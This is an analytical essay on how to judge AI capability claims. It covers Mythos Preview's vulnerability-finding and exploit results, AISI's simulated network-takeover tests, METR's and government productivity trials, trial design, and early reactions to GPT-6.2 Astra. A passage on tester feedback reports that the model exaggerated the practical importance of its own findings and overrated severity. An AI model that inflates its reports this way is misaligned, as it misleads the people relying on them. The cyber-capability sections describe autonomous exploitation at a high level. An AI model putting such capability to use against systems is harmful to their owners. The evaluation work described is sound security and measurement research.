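Mythos Preview did much worse on curl, a free data-transfer program that is very widely used by other software. A scan in May produced five findings that the model labeled as confirmed. The maintainers accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and rejected the other four, of which three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug with no effect on security.

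Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the model was not significantly better than existing AI tools and that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. Of everyone who reported results, he had the least reason to flatter Anthropic, because curl sells no security service and its maintainers have to spend hours on every false alarm.

Stenberg's test was also unusually hard. Three other AI tools had already scanned curl and led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, according to daily.dev's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a summary of his account. If those tools had left only one vulnerability, even a perfect scanner would have found only one. The result is good evidence that earlier AI tools could find most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl. It can't show whether Mythos Preview or the earlier tools would have found more in code that nobody had scanned.

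The high share of false alarms has a similar explanation. Suppose a scanner finds every real flaw in a program but also produces three false reports. In a program with 30 real flaws, 9% of its reports would be false, and in a program with two, 60% would be. A scanner can therefore look unreliable on very clean code and reliable elsewhere, even if it makes the same number of mistakes on each program.

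Anthropic's much larger review of other open-source software fits this pattern. By May 22 the company had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Six independent security firms had checked 1,752 of these, with Anthropic doing a small part of the work itself. The reviewers judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

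The second figure is well below what readers might have expected from the April announcement. Carlini and colleagues had reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and had used this to project thousands more serious flaws. The larger review shows that the model rates flaws as serious too often. If the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, applying the new rate to all 6,202 findings gives nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That would still be remarkable, but the total doesn't show how many an older model would have found with the same effort.

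### Did the model or the spending find more flaws?

Epoch AI also looked beyond the partners' own accounts by counting the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations in the public catalogue. It compared each month's count with the monthly average for 2025. The count was 142% above that average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise began just as Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners.

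The timing makes the model an obvious explanation for the rise in recorded flaws, but Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs revealed a 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings. At that price, $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of the same size. OpenAI was funding similar work through its own programme, Daybreak. If organisations had spent the same money on running Opus 4.6, the number of recorded flaws would probably have risen too, but nobody knows by how much.

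Staff time also increased. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and Palo Alto Networks assigned hundreds of engineers. Publicity about Mythos Preview may have led other companies to look harder with the tools they had.

How companies publish flaws also affects the count. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs it had found internally in Firefox 150 under three CVEs, while another company might have listed each one separately. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Oracle fixed at least 450 flaws in one quarterly update and then moved to monthly updates for critical problems, which can shift flaws from one month's count to another's. Epoch AI expects the totals for April and May to grow further because some flaws enter the catalogue long after they are discovered.

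To separate the model's effect from the effect of spending, somebody would have to run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget. A good version of the test would work like this:

1. The testers choose several large programs and freeze a copy of each, so that neither model benefits from the other's fixes.
2. They give both models the same tools and spend equal effort on adapting the harness to each.
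3. They run each model several times at a fixed budget. Because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, they make one comparison at equal cost and another at equal numbers of tokens.
4. Reviewers check the reports without knowing which model wrote them.
5. The testers count the distinct serious flaws each model found, its false alarms and the hours of review it required.
6. They repeat the test with a larger budget.

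The following invented results show why the last step matters.

| Model | Serious flaws found for $10,000 | For $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 60 |
| Newer model | 30 | 90 |

A company that switched from the older model with the small budget to the newer one with the large budget would find 90 flaws instead of 20, or 4.5 times as many. At either budget, the newer model finds only 1.5 times as many flaws as the older one. The rest of the increase comes from spending ten times as much.

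In the closest published test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

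The models had equal numbers of runs but not necessarily equal spending. Opus 4.6 cost about a fifth as much to run, so the same money could have bought it several times as many runs, which might have closed much of the gap at the mild levels. It is much less likely to have matched the ten successes at level 5, because it reached level 3 only once in about 7,000 runs.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

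Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had no product to sell and no software of its own to repair. Its paper, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each.

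The second test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

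Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is the more reliable comparison. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which according to IAPS was the most Opus 4.6 had managed in any single attempt.

The institute described the test's limits. Its network had no staff defending it and lacked security software that real companies often use. Models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, and they began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help once inside, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

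Because the test networks were built to contain weaknesses, the results are good outside support for Anthropic's claim that the model can carry out attacks, but only indirect support for its claim that the model can find unknown flaws in mature software like Firefox.

### Seven months ahead, but on exploits

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into a single index, which let it compare models tested on different benchmarks. The leading scores had followed a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

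Two checkpoints carried the name Mythos Preview. Some outside evaluators had tested an early internal one, which was about level with GPT-5.5. The one that Anthropic gave its partners on April 7 was much stronger. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, but Epoch AI found that they had often been comparing GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint.

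AISI's results show how much the version tested could matter. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. Epoch AI notes that the April checkpoint later completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time. Mozilla, too, described the model it used in April as an "early version", without saying which one. Readers of the early tests would have underestimated Mythos Preview, whereas readers who relied on the tested version of OpenAI's o3 expected too much of the released one.

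The other source of confusion was saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. The maximum may be below 100%, because some questions contain mistakes or can't be solved. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, were too vague for any model to use. Two models that both score near 95% on CyberGym may still differ greatly on harder tasks.

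Two newer benchmarks with more room for scores to rise, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. ExploitBench scores partial progress towards an exploit for 41 flaws in one browser component. ExploitGym tests whether models can build exploits for 898 flaws in several kinds of software. Many of the ExploitGym flaws can't lead to a complete attack, so Epoch AI had to estimate the highest possible score. It chose 65% and found that the choice made little difference.

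According to Epoch AI, much of the improvement behind the seven-month estimate came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks, and SCONE-Bench. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench, and its May update says it also supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic may not have seen the tasks in advance, but OpenAI's arrangement with FrontierMath gives readers good reason to ask whether it did. The ExploitBench team published complete records of its runs for the other models but not for the April checkpoint. AISI's results have no such connection to Anthropic and point in the same direction, so the conclusion that Mythos Preview was a large advance seems sound, even if seven months is too high.

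Epoch AI did not reach such an estimate for finding flaws, because it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that ability and thought the spending made the rise in recorded flaws too hard to interpret. Its best guess was that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already very good too. The new model may be better mainly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. The firms' 62.4% result makes the improvement in judging seriousness less certain, because it shows frequent overrating and includes no older model for comparison.

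### The sceptics and their critics

Gary Marcus, who had also criticised OpenAI's presentation of o3, was among the first sceptics. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was probably not as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who didn't doubt some of the results but complained that outsiders couldn't test the model and that Anthropic hadn't made clear what part people played in finding the flaws.

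The institute's tests partly answered the first complaint, but the second has held up better. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning, but they don't say how often such attempts failed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that early users consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. Cisco, a launch partner, wrote that such models are wrong often enough to make "unreviewed output worthless".

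Readers who see only the tester quotations Anthropic selects can miss the testers' criticisms. Anthropic's May update quotes XBOW, which sells AI-powered penetration testing, praising the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision". Axios reports that XBOW also found the model less powerful at confirming that an exploit works, and said the model sometimes exaggerated the practical importance of its findings.

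AISLE, a start-up whose own tool had scanned curl, made a more technical objection. It tested small open-weight models on several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, and said that some of the models could recognise them. If a small, cheap model can do that, the flaws may have stayed hidden for decades mainly because nobody had paid for a search.

But AISLE's test was easier than Anthropic's because AISLE already knew which flaws it was looking for. Finding a flaw in millions of lines of code takes many correct decisions about where to look, and a model that often reports flaws that don't exist could recognise the right one and still be useless for the search. A fairer test would have counted the small models' false alarms on code without known flaws. Still, the result agrees with Cloudflare's and curl's experience that older models could find many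 of the same bugs, and it makes it less likely that Mythos is hugely better at finding them.

Security professionals interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) mostly took a middle position. One early user with long experience in vulnerability research said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". They added that Mythos Preview could find more with a weaker prompt, whereas older models needed detailed instructions. This could be an important improvement that a count of flaws would miss, because the partners who did the counting had experts to write good instructions.

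Wiblin replied to the sceptics that the direct comparisons favoured Anthropic, especially the 181 Firefox exploits against two. Epoch AI's later analysis largely supports this. He added that older models might have been able to find the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, but nobody had found it with them. This argument is weaker, since it is unclear whether anyone had spent a comparable sum searching OpenBSD with an older model. He also noted that Anthropic had published hashes of flaws it couldn't yet disclose, which would embarrass the company if the flaws turned out not to exist.

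Wiblin thought there was about an even chance that people had overstated the model's abilities, and he withdrew one of his own claims. In April he had described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later wrote that the model might find serious flaws in every major system but be unable to combine enough of them to break in, and that Anthropic hadn't published enough to settle the question. He had mistakenly treated evidence that the model could find flaws as evidence that it could carry out complete attacks on well-defended computers, which neither the partners nor AISI had tested.

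### After the wider release

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted form, Mythos 5, to selected defenders.

The public release did little to settle the argument because Fable 5 had safeguards on cybersecurity prompts. On CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of complete attacks, Anthropic reported 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was newer than the model Anthropic had used for its April comparisons, so Mythos Preview's lead was not simply due to comparison with an old model. Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, as Epoch AI also concluded.

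The US government then used its export control powers to order a halt to all use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order shows that officials took the models' abilities seriously, but it is weak evidence of what the models can do, since a government may act on a possible danger before anyone has measured it. By late August, Palo Alto Networks was advertising its service with Mythos 5.

On October 6 Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access, and qualifying security professionals can apply. It covers Mythos 5.1 and the company's ordinary models, with fewer blocked requests, and takes in the members of Project Glasswing. Many more security teams can therefore compare a Mythos model with an older one on the same code with the same budget, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

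## Controlled trials: what users reported and what was measured

Most customer reports depend on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken without the new model. Palo Alto Networks' comparison of three weeks with a year of testing was one such estimate. Nobody can observe how long the same work would have taken, because a worker who has finished a task with AI can't do it afresh without AI. A controlled trial provides a measured comparison by randomly assigning some tasks or workers to go without the tool. Some trials have also asked participants how much they thought the tool had helped, and the answers were sometimes badly wrong.

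### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI made 16 experienced programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report that the participants had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and the trial went like this:

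1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. It allowed AI on 136 of the 246 completed tasks and forbade it on 110.
3. The developers did the work. When they could use AI, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
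4. Another programmer usually reviewed the code, and the developer made any changes the reviewer wanted.
5. The developers recorded how long each task had taken, including those changes.
6. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

METR fixed the tasks before the coin toss so that AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more work done. METR's developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain.

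They were in fact slower. For a task that would take an hour without AI, the forecasts and results work out as follows:

| Source | Change in working time with AI | Length of a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
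| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the result was only just statistically significant. The developers' misjudgement is much harder to explain as chance, because even if the true slowdown was 2%, they were wrong by 22 percentage points. METR (2025) therefore considered the finding that people estimate their speedup badly much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down.

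The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they could tell a long task from a short one. They misjudged only the difference that AI made. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, but METR found no clear evidence for this explanation.

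### Limits of the 2025 result

These developers had unusually little to gain from AI because they already knew their code well, and much of what a newcomer would need to know about the projects wasn't written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up even these developers.

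The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This suggests that inexperience with Cursor doesn't explain the slowdown, but with only 16 developers, comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence.

The participants also timed themselves and knew when they were using AI. METR compared some of their times with the screen recordings, and other ways of calculating the result still showed a slowdown, so careless timekeeping is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

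The most serious objection concerns which tasks the developers submitted. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear that random assignment would forbid using AI on them. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in a trial, so it can't show how AI would affect tasks that nobody submitted.

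### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
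| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI now saves time, although neither rules out a small slowdown. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the selection problem had become much worse. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

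The missing tasks may be the ones on which AI helps most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Including a few such tasks could have changed the result considerably.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, examined how much this selection might matter. It found speedups from 5% to 25% in different parts of the data, compared with about 6% overall. Deliberately favouring the higher values raised the overall estimate to 20%. This correction is useful, but it still relies on tasks that developers were willing to submit, so it could miss the largest gains.

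METR concluded that developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown is therefore a result about early-2025 tools, and METR has not yet been able to produce a reliable figure for current ones.

### What technical workers believed in 2026

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording.

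Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer. Without AI, the researcher might not have built the dashboard at all, and it may add little to the project.

The threefold speedup reported in the survey means that a task takes 67% less time, while the returning developers in the second trial took only 18% less. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies covered different people at different times and the trial lacked many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared users' beliefs with the results of a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure. It is therefore unknown whether today's users still overestimate their gains by about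 40 percentage points.

Some users still seem to overstate their gains. METR examined seven respondents who claimed a tenfold or greater increase in value on at least two questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller increases than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. The sample may also have favoured enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

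Records of AI use can mislead in a similar way. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated from seven employees' Claude Code sessions that the tool made the tasks they used it for about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The author treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, which was probably much lower. For example, if AI makes 30% of a week's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole week's work takes 70% + 3% = 73% of the original time, a speedup of only 1.4 times.

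Users don't always overestimate the gain. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of GitHub Copilot on the task of building a simple web server, participants estimated a gain of 35%, while the measured gain was 55.8%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports a wide interval for the measured gain, from 21% to 89%, so the participants may have been roughly right. A reader therefore can't correct a customer's report simply by subtracting 40 points.

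Across the wider literature, self-reports are usually more favourable than objective measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on coding assistants, found more positive results for perceived gains than for measured ones. *Vibe Coding* found a difference of about 70 percentage points between the highest self-reported or vendor-reported gains and the lowest independent measurements. It goes too far in attributing the difference between METR's trial and an Anthropic study, in which staff reported a 50% gain, to the method of measurement alone. Anthropic's engineers and METR's open-source developers also had different projects and different experience with AI.

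### Experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company

Companies can also give a tool to some employees at random and count what everyone produces. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three such experiments with an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as programmers typed. The experiments ran between September 2022 and December 2023. The main measure was the number of pull requests, which are pieces of work a programmer submits for review.

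| Company | Developers | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | 320 | +18% | 19 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | +54% | 43 |
| Combined estimate | 4,867 in the analysis | +26% | 10 |

The combined estimate has a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, so Copilot probably increased output, but by an uncertain amount. The results from Accenture and the manufacturer are each consistent with no effect. The result from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has 64% of the weight in the combined estimate because it was the most precise.

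Even with thousands of developers, the experiments were noisy because output varied greatly from week to week and many developers ignored the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. The company ended its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI assistants and wanted one too. The 26% gain is for developers who adopted Copilot because the experiment gave them access. The average gain among everyone offered it was smaller.

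Counting pull requests has the weakness METR wanted to avoid, because AI might lead developers to split their work into smaller pieces. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by about 17%.

Cui and colleagues also disclosed a second Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. They estimated, with some assumptions about who had used Copilot, that pull requests fell by 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this experiment lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%. There were good reasons to give this experiment little weight, but a vendor might have left it out of an announcement.

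### Minutes saved in the British civil service

British government departments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The largest trial gave it to 20,000 staff in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure comes from a survey in which users chose a range of minutes. The Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints of those ranges, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group.

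The service also ran a trial of AI coding assistants. Its summary, *AI coding assistant trial* (2025), states that participants "saved an average of 56 minutes a working day". Users had reported this saving, but only Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) makes that clear in its headline result, so a reader of the summary could easily take the 56 minutes for a measurement.

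Other departments used stronger designs. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those of 2,535 staff without a licence, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. But many of the users had volunteered or been put forward by colleagues, so they may have been keener on AI than the other staff. The tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 licences at random. According to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, HMRC estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week after adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey.

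The three Copilot estimates work out to 130, 95 and 60 minutes saved per five-day week. Stricter methods gave smaller estimates, as one would expect if enthusiastic users had inflated the first figure. But the departments do different work and asked different questions, and all three estimates still depend on what staff reported.

For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade collected 300 diaries and also watched people work. In the diaries, staff recorded each use of Copilot and estimated how long the task would have taken without it. The department then adjusted the savings, counting the time as lost if someone hadn't used Copilot's output or had done a task only because Copilot was available. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5.

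The department also set short tasks for six people with Copilot and five without it. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Average saving in diaries, after adjustment | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.8 hours | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 |
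| Making slides | None | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 0.6 hours | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

The diaries and observations agree that Copilot helped with summaries, but they conflict on data analysis, where the observed users were slower and less accurate. Copilot users finished their slides nearly eight minutes sooner, but the slides were much less accurate, which is why a trial has to measure quality as well as time. With only eleven participants, one unusually skilled person could have changed a row of the table, so these results don't reliably measure Copilot and are mainly a reason to doubt the diaries.

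In the same pilot, 72% of the diary-keepers were satisfied with Copilot. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, although it had collected little data on this. Satisfaction helps predict whether staff will use a tool, but it is weak evidence of how much more work they will do.

### Testing a model before its release

None of these trials tested an unreleased model, but *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) shows how a developer might arrange such a test. When Copilot was new, companies could buy only a few licences, so researchers persuaded 56 companies to allocate some at random among more than 6,000 suitable workers. The researchers then used Microsoft's usage records to measure email, meetings and documents for both groups. A developer with a limited number of early-access places could likewise choose at random among qualified applicants.

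Most companies kept to the random allocation for six months, far longer than early testers usually have. A faster trial would compare two models directly. For example, a bank with three weeks for testing could compare how well an unreleased model and its current model fix software bugs.

Before anyone tries the new model, the bank should draw the tasks at random from its list of known faults and write down what counts as a successful repair. Otherwise staff may choose faults that they expect AI to fix, or change the standard after seeing the results.

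The new model should be compared with the bank's current model, with both given the same tools, computing budget and help from engineers. A comparison with unaided staff would credit the new model with improvements the bank already gets from its current one. Using the current model also avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody has to work without AI.

If the models work alone, each can attempt every fault, starting from an identical copy of the software. If employees work with the models, they can't repair the same fault twice without learning from the first attempt, so the bank should randomly choose which model they use for each fault. It should also hide the model's name from them if it can, because they might otherwise try harder with the new one or expect it to be better.

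The graders should also see the repairs in random order and without the models' names. They should record how long they spend checking and correcting each repair, because a model that works quickly but leaves errors may save no time.

The bank should keep every result, including refusals, crashes and tasks that employees gave up on, and count each one under the model assigned to that task. If a weaker model answers in place of the new one, as happened with Claude Fable 5, the bank should mark those tasks. It should also record which checkpoint it tested and repeat some of the tests after release, in case the developer has changed the model. The trial will be much stronger evidence for outsiders if the bank publishes its plan in advance and the developer agrees to let the bank publish the results whatever they are.

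### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose the current model repairs 60% of the faults and the new one repairs 70%. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when the models are equally good. If each model gets its own random set of tasks, the number required for each is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

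Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, 65%. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, with 1.96 corresponding to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The two terms in the square brackets are about 1.32 and 0.56 and add up to about 1.89. Squaring the unrounded sum gives 3.56, and dividing by 0.10² gives 356 tasks per model.

| Success rate of the new model, against 60% | Tasks needed per model |
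|---|---|
| 65% | 1,471 |
| 70% | 356 |
| 80% | 82 |
| 90% | 32 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. A customer who tries 30 tasks with each model can detect only a very large improvement. If the true success rates were 70% and 60%, the better model would still score lower about one time in six.

Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number needed considerably, because neither model can get an easier set of faults. If the new model alone repairs 15% of the faults, the old model alone repairs 5%, and both succeed or both fail on the rest, the bank would need about 155 faults in total. If the models' successes were unrelated, each model would need almost as many faults as it would if they were given separate sets.

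Measuring people's output takes much more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change, a trial needs a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. Cui and colleagues combined experiments on nearly 5,000 developers and got a standard error of 10.3 points, so a trial with the same weaknesses would need about 40,000 developers. METR's first trial was more efficient because each developer worked under both conditions. By a similar calculation, its design would need roughly 1,700 tasks, or 3,400 hours of work at two hours per task. A hundred developers could do that in about a week, but few companies would spend that much staff time on a model they can't yet buy.

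Small trials are especially poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails a proportion p of tasks, its chance of completing 30 independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^30, which is about 5% when p is 9.5%. A customer who reports no failures in 30 tasks therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 9.5%.

If a model completes every task, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence, which is 10% for 30 tasks. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the customer would need 299 tasks without a failure. Running the same 30 tasks ten times wouldn't be enough, because a model that handles those 30 reliably may still fail on other kinds of tasks.

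## GPT-6.2 Astra: early testers and benchmarks pointed different ways

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, after giving a few well-known users early access. Each tried the model on work they chose themselves, without controlled trials, and posted an opinion. Most opinions were unfavourable, although the model came first or close to first in the main independent rankings.

### What the early testers said

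Theo Browne, a programmer who makes videos about software, worked with the model on one project for eleven days and got no useful result. Three other testers were also critical: Dan Shipper, who runs a media company that reviews AI models; Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI; and Matt Shumer, whose claims about Reflection 70B had failed outside tests. Max Weinbach, a technology analyst, viewed the model favourably.

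Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that testers repeatedly complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on assignments too early and wrote summaries that were hard to understand. In one case, days of attempted improvements to a project's code left it performing worse. Testers also praised the model for spotting problems other models had missed, finding unconventional solutions and producing impressive 3D work.

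Four of the five testers were critics, but they weren't a random sample of users. OpenAI picked the testers, the testers picked the tasks, and the opinions that spread furthest online may not be typical. In a random sample, four critics out of five would be striking, because if 70% of all users liked the model, five users picked at random would include four or more critics only about 3% of the time.

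The critics had praised other models. Eight days before the release, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "very impressive" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, after similar early access. Shipper was enthusiastic in September about how GPT-6 Astra, the earlier OpenAI model, operated ordinary software.

OpenAI's best defence came from its employee Thibault Sottiaux, who replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them. If Browne's eleven days with the model ended at the launch, he spent at least seven of them on older checkpoints. His report would then mostly describe a model that customers never received, and might underrate the released one, as early outside tests underrated Mythos Preview.

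The late changes can't have fixed everything, because OpenAI conceded part of the criticism. Sottiaux said the company still had to improve the models' creative taste and ease of use. Sam Altman wrote in his launch post that OpenAI had "more work ahead" on making the models nice to work with.

### What the rankings measured

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as the company's model for "your hardest projects" and promised professional work that matches industry standards. The announcement included charts for nine benchmarks, one of them an internal OpenAI test. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI selected the charts to favour its models. In most of them, Anthropic's best scores were similar but cost far more to reach.

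Independent rankings supported the claim that Astra was among the strongest models. Two days after the release, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that Astra had matched Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and was three points behind on Artificial Analysis' index. Fable 5.2 led on the second index only at its highest reasoning setting; at the next setting down, both models scored 62.

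Astra also came first on GDPx, a new benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. If every task counts equally, the gap is about six tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

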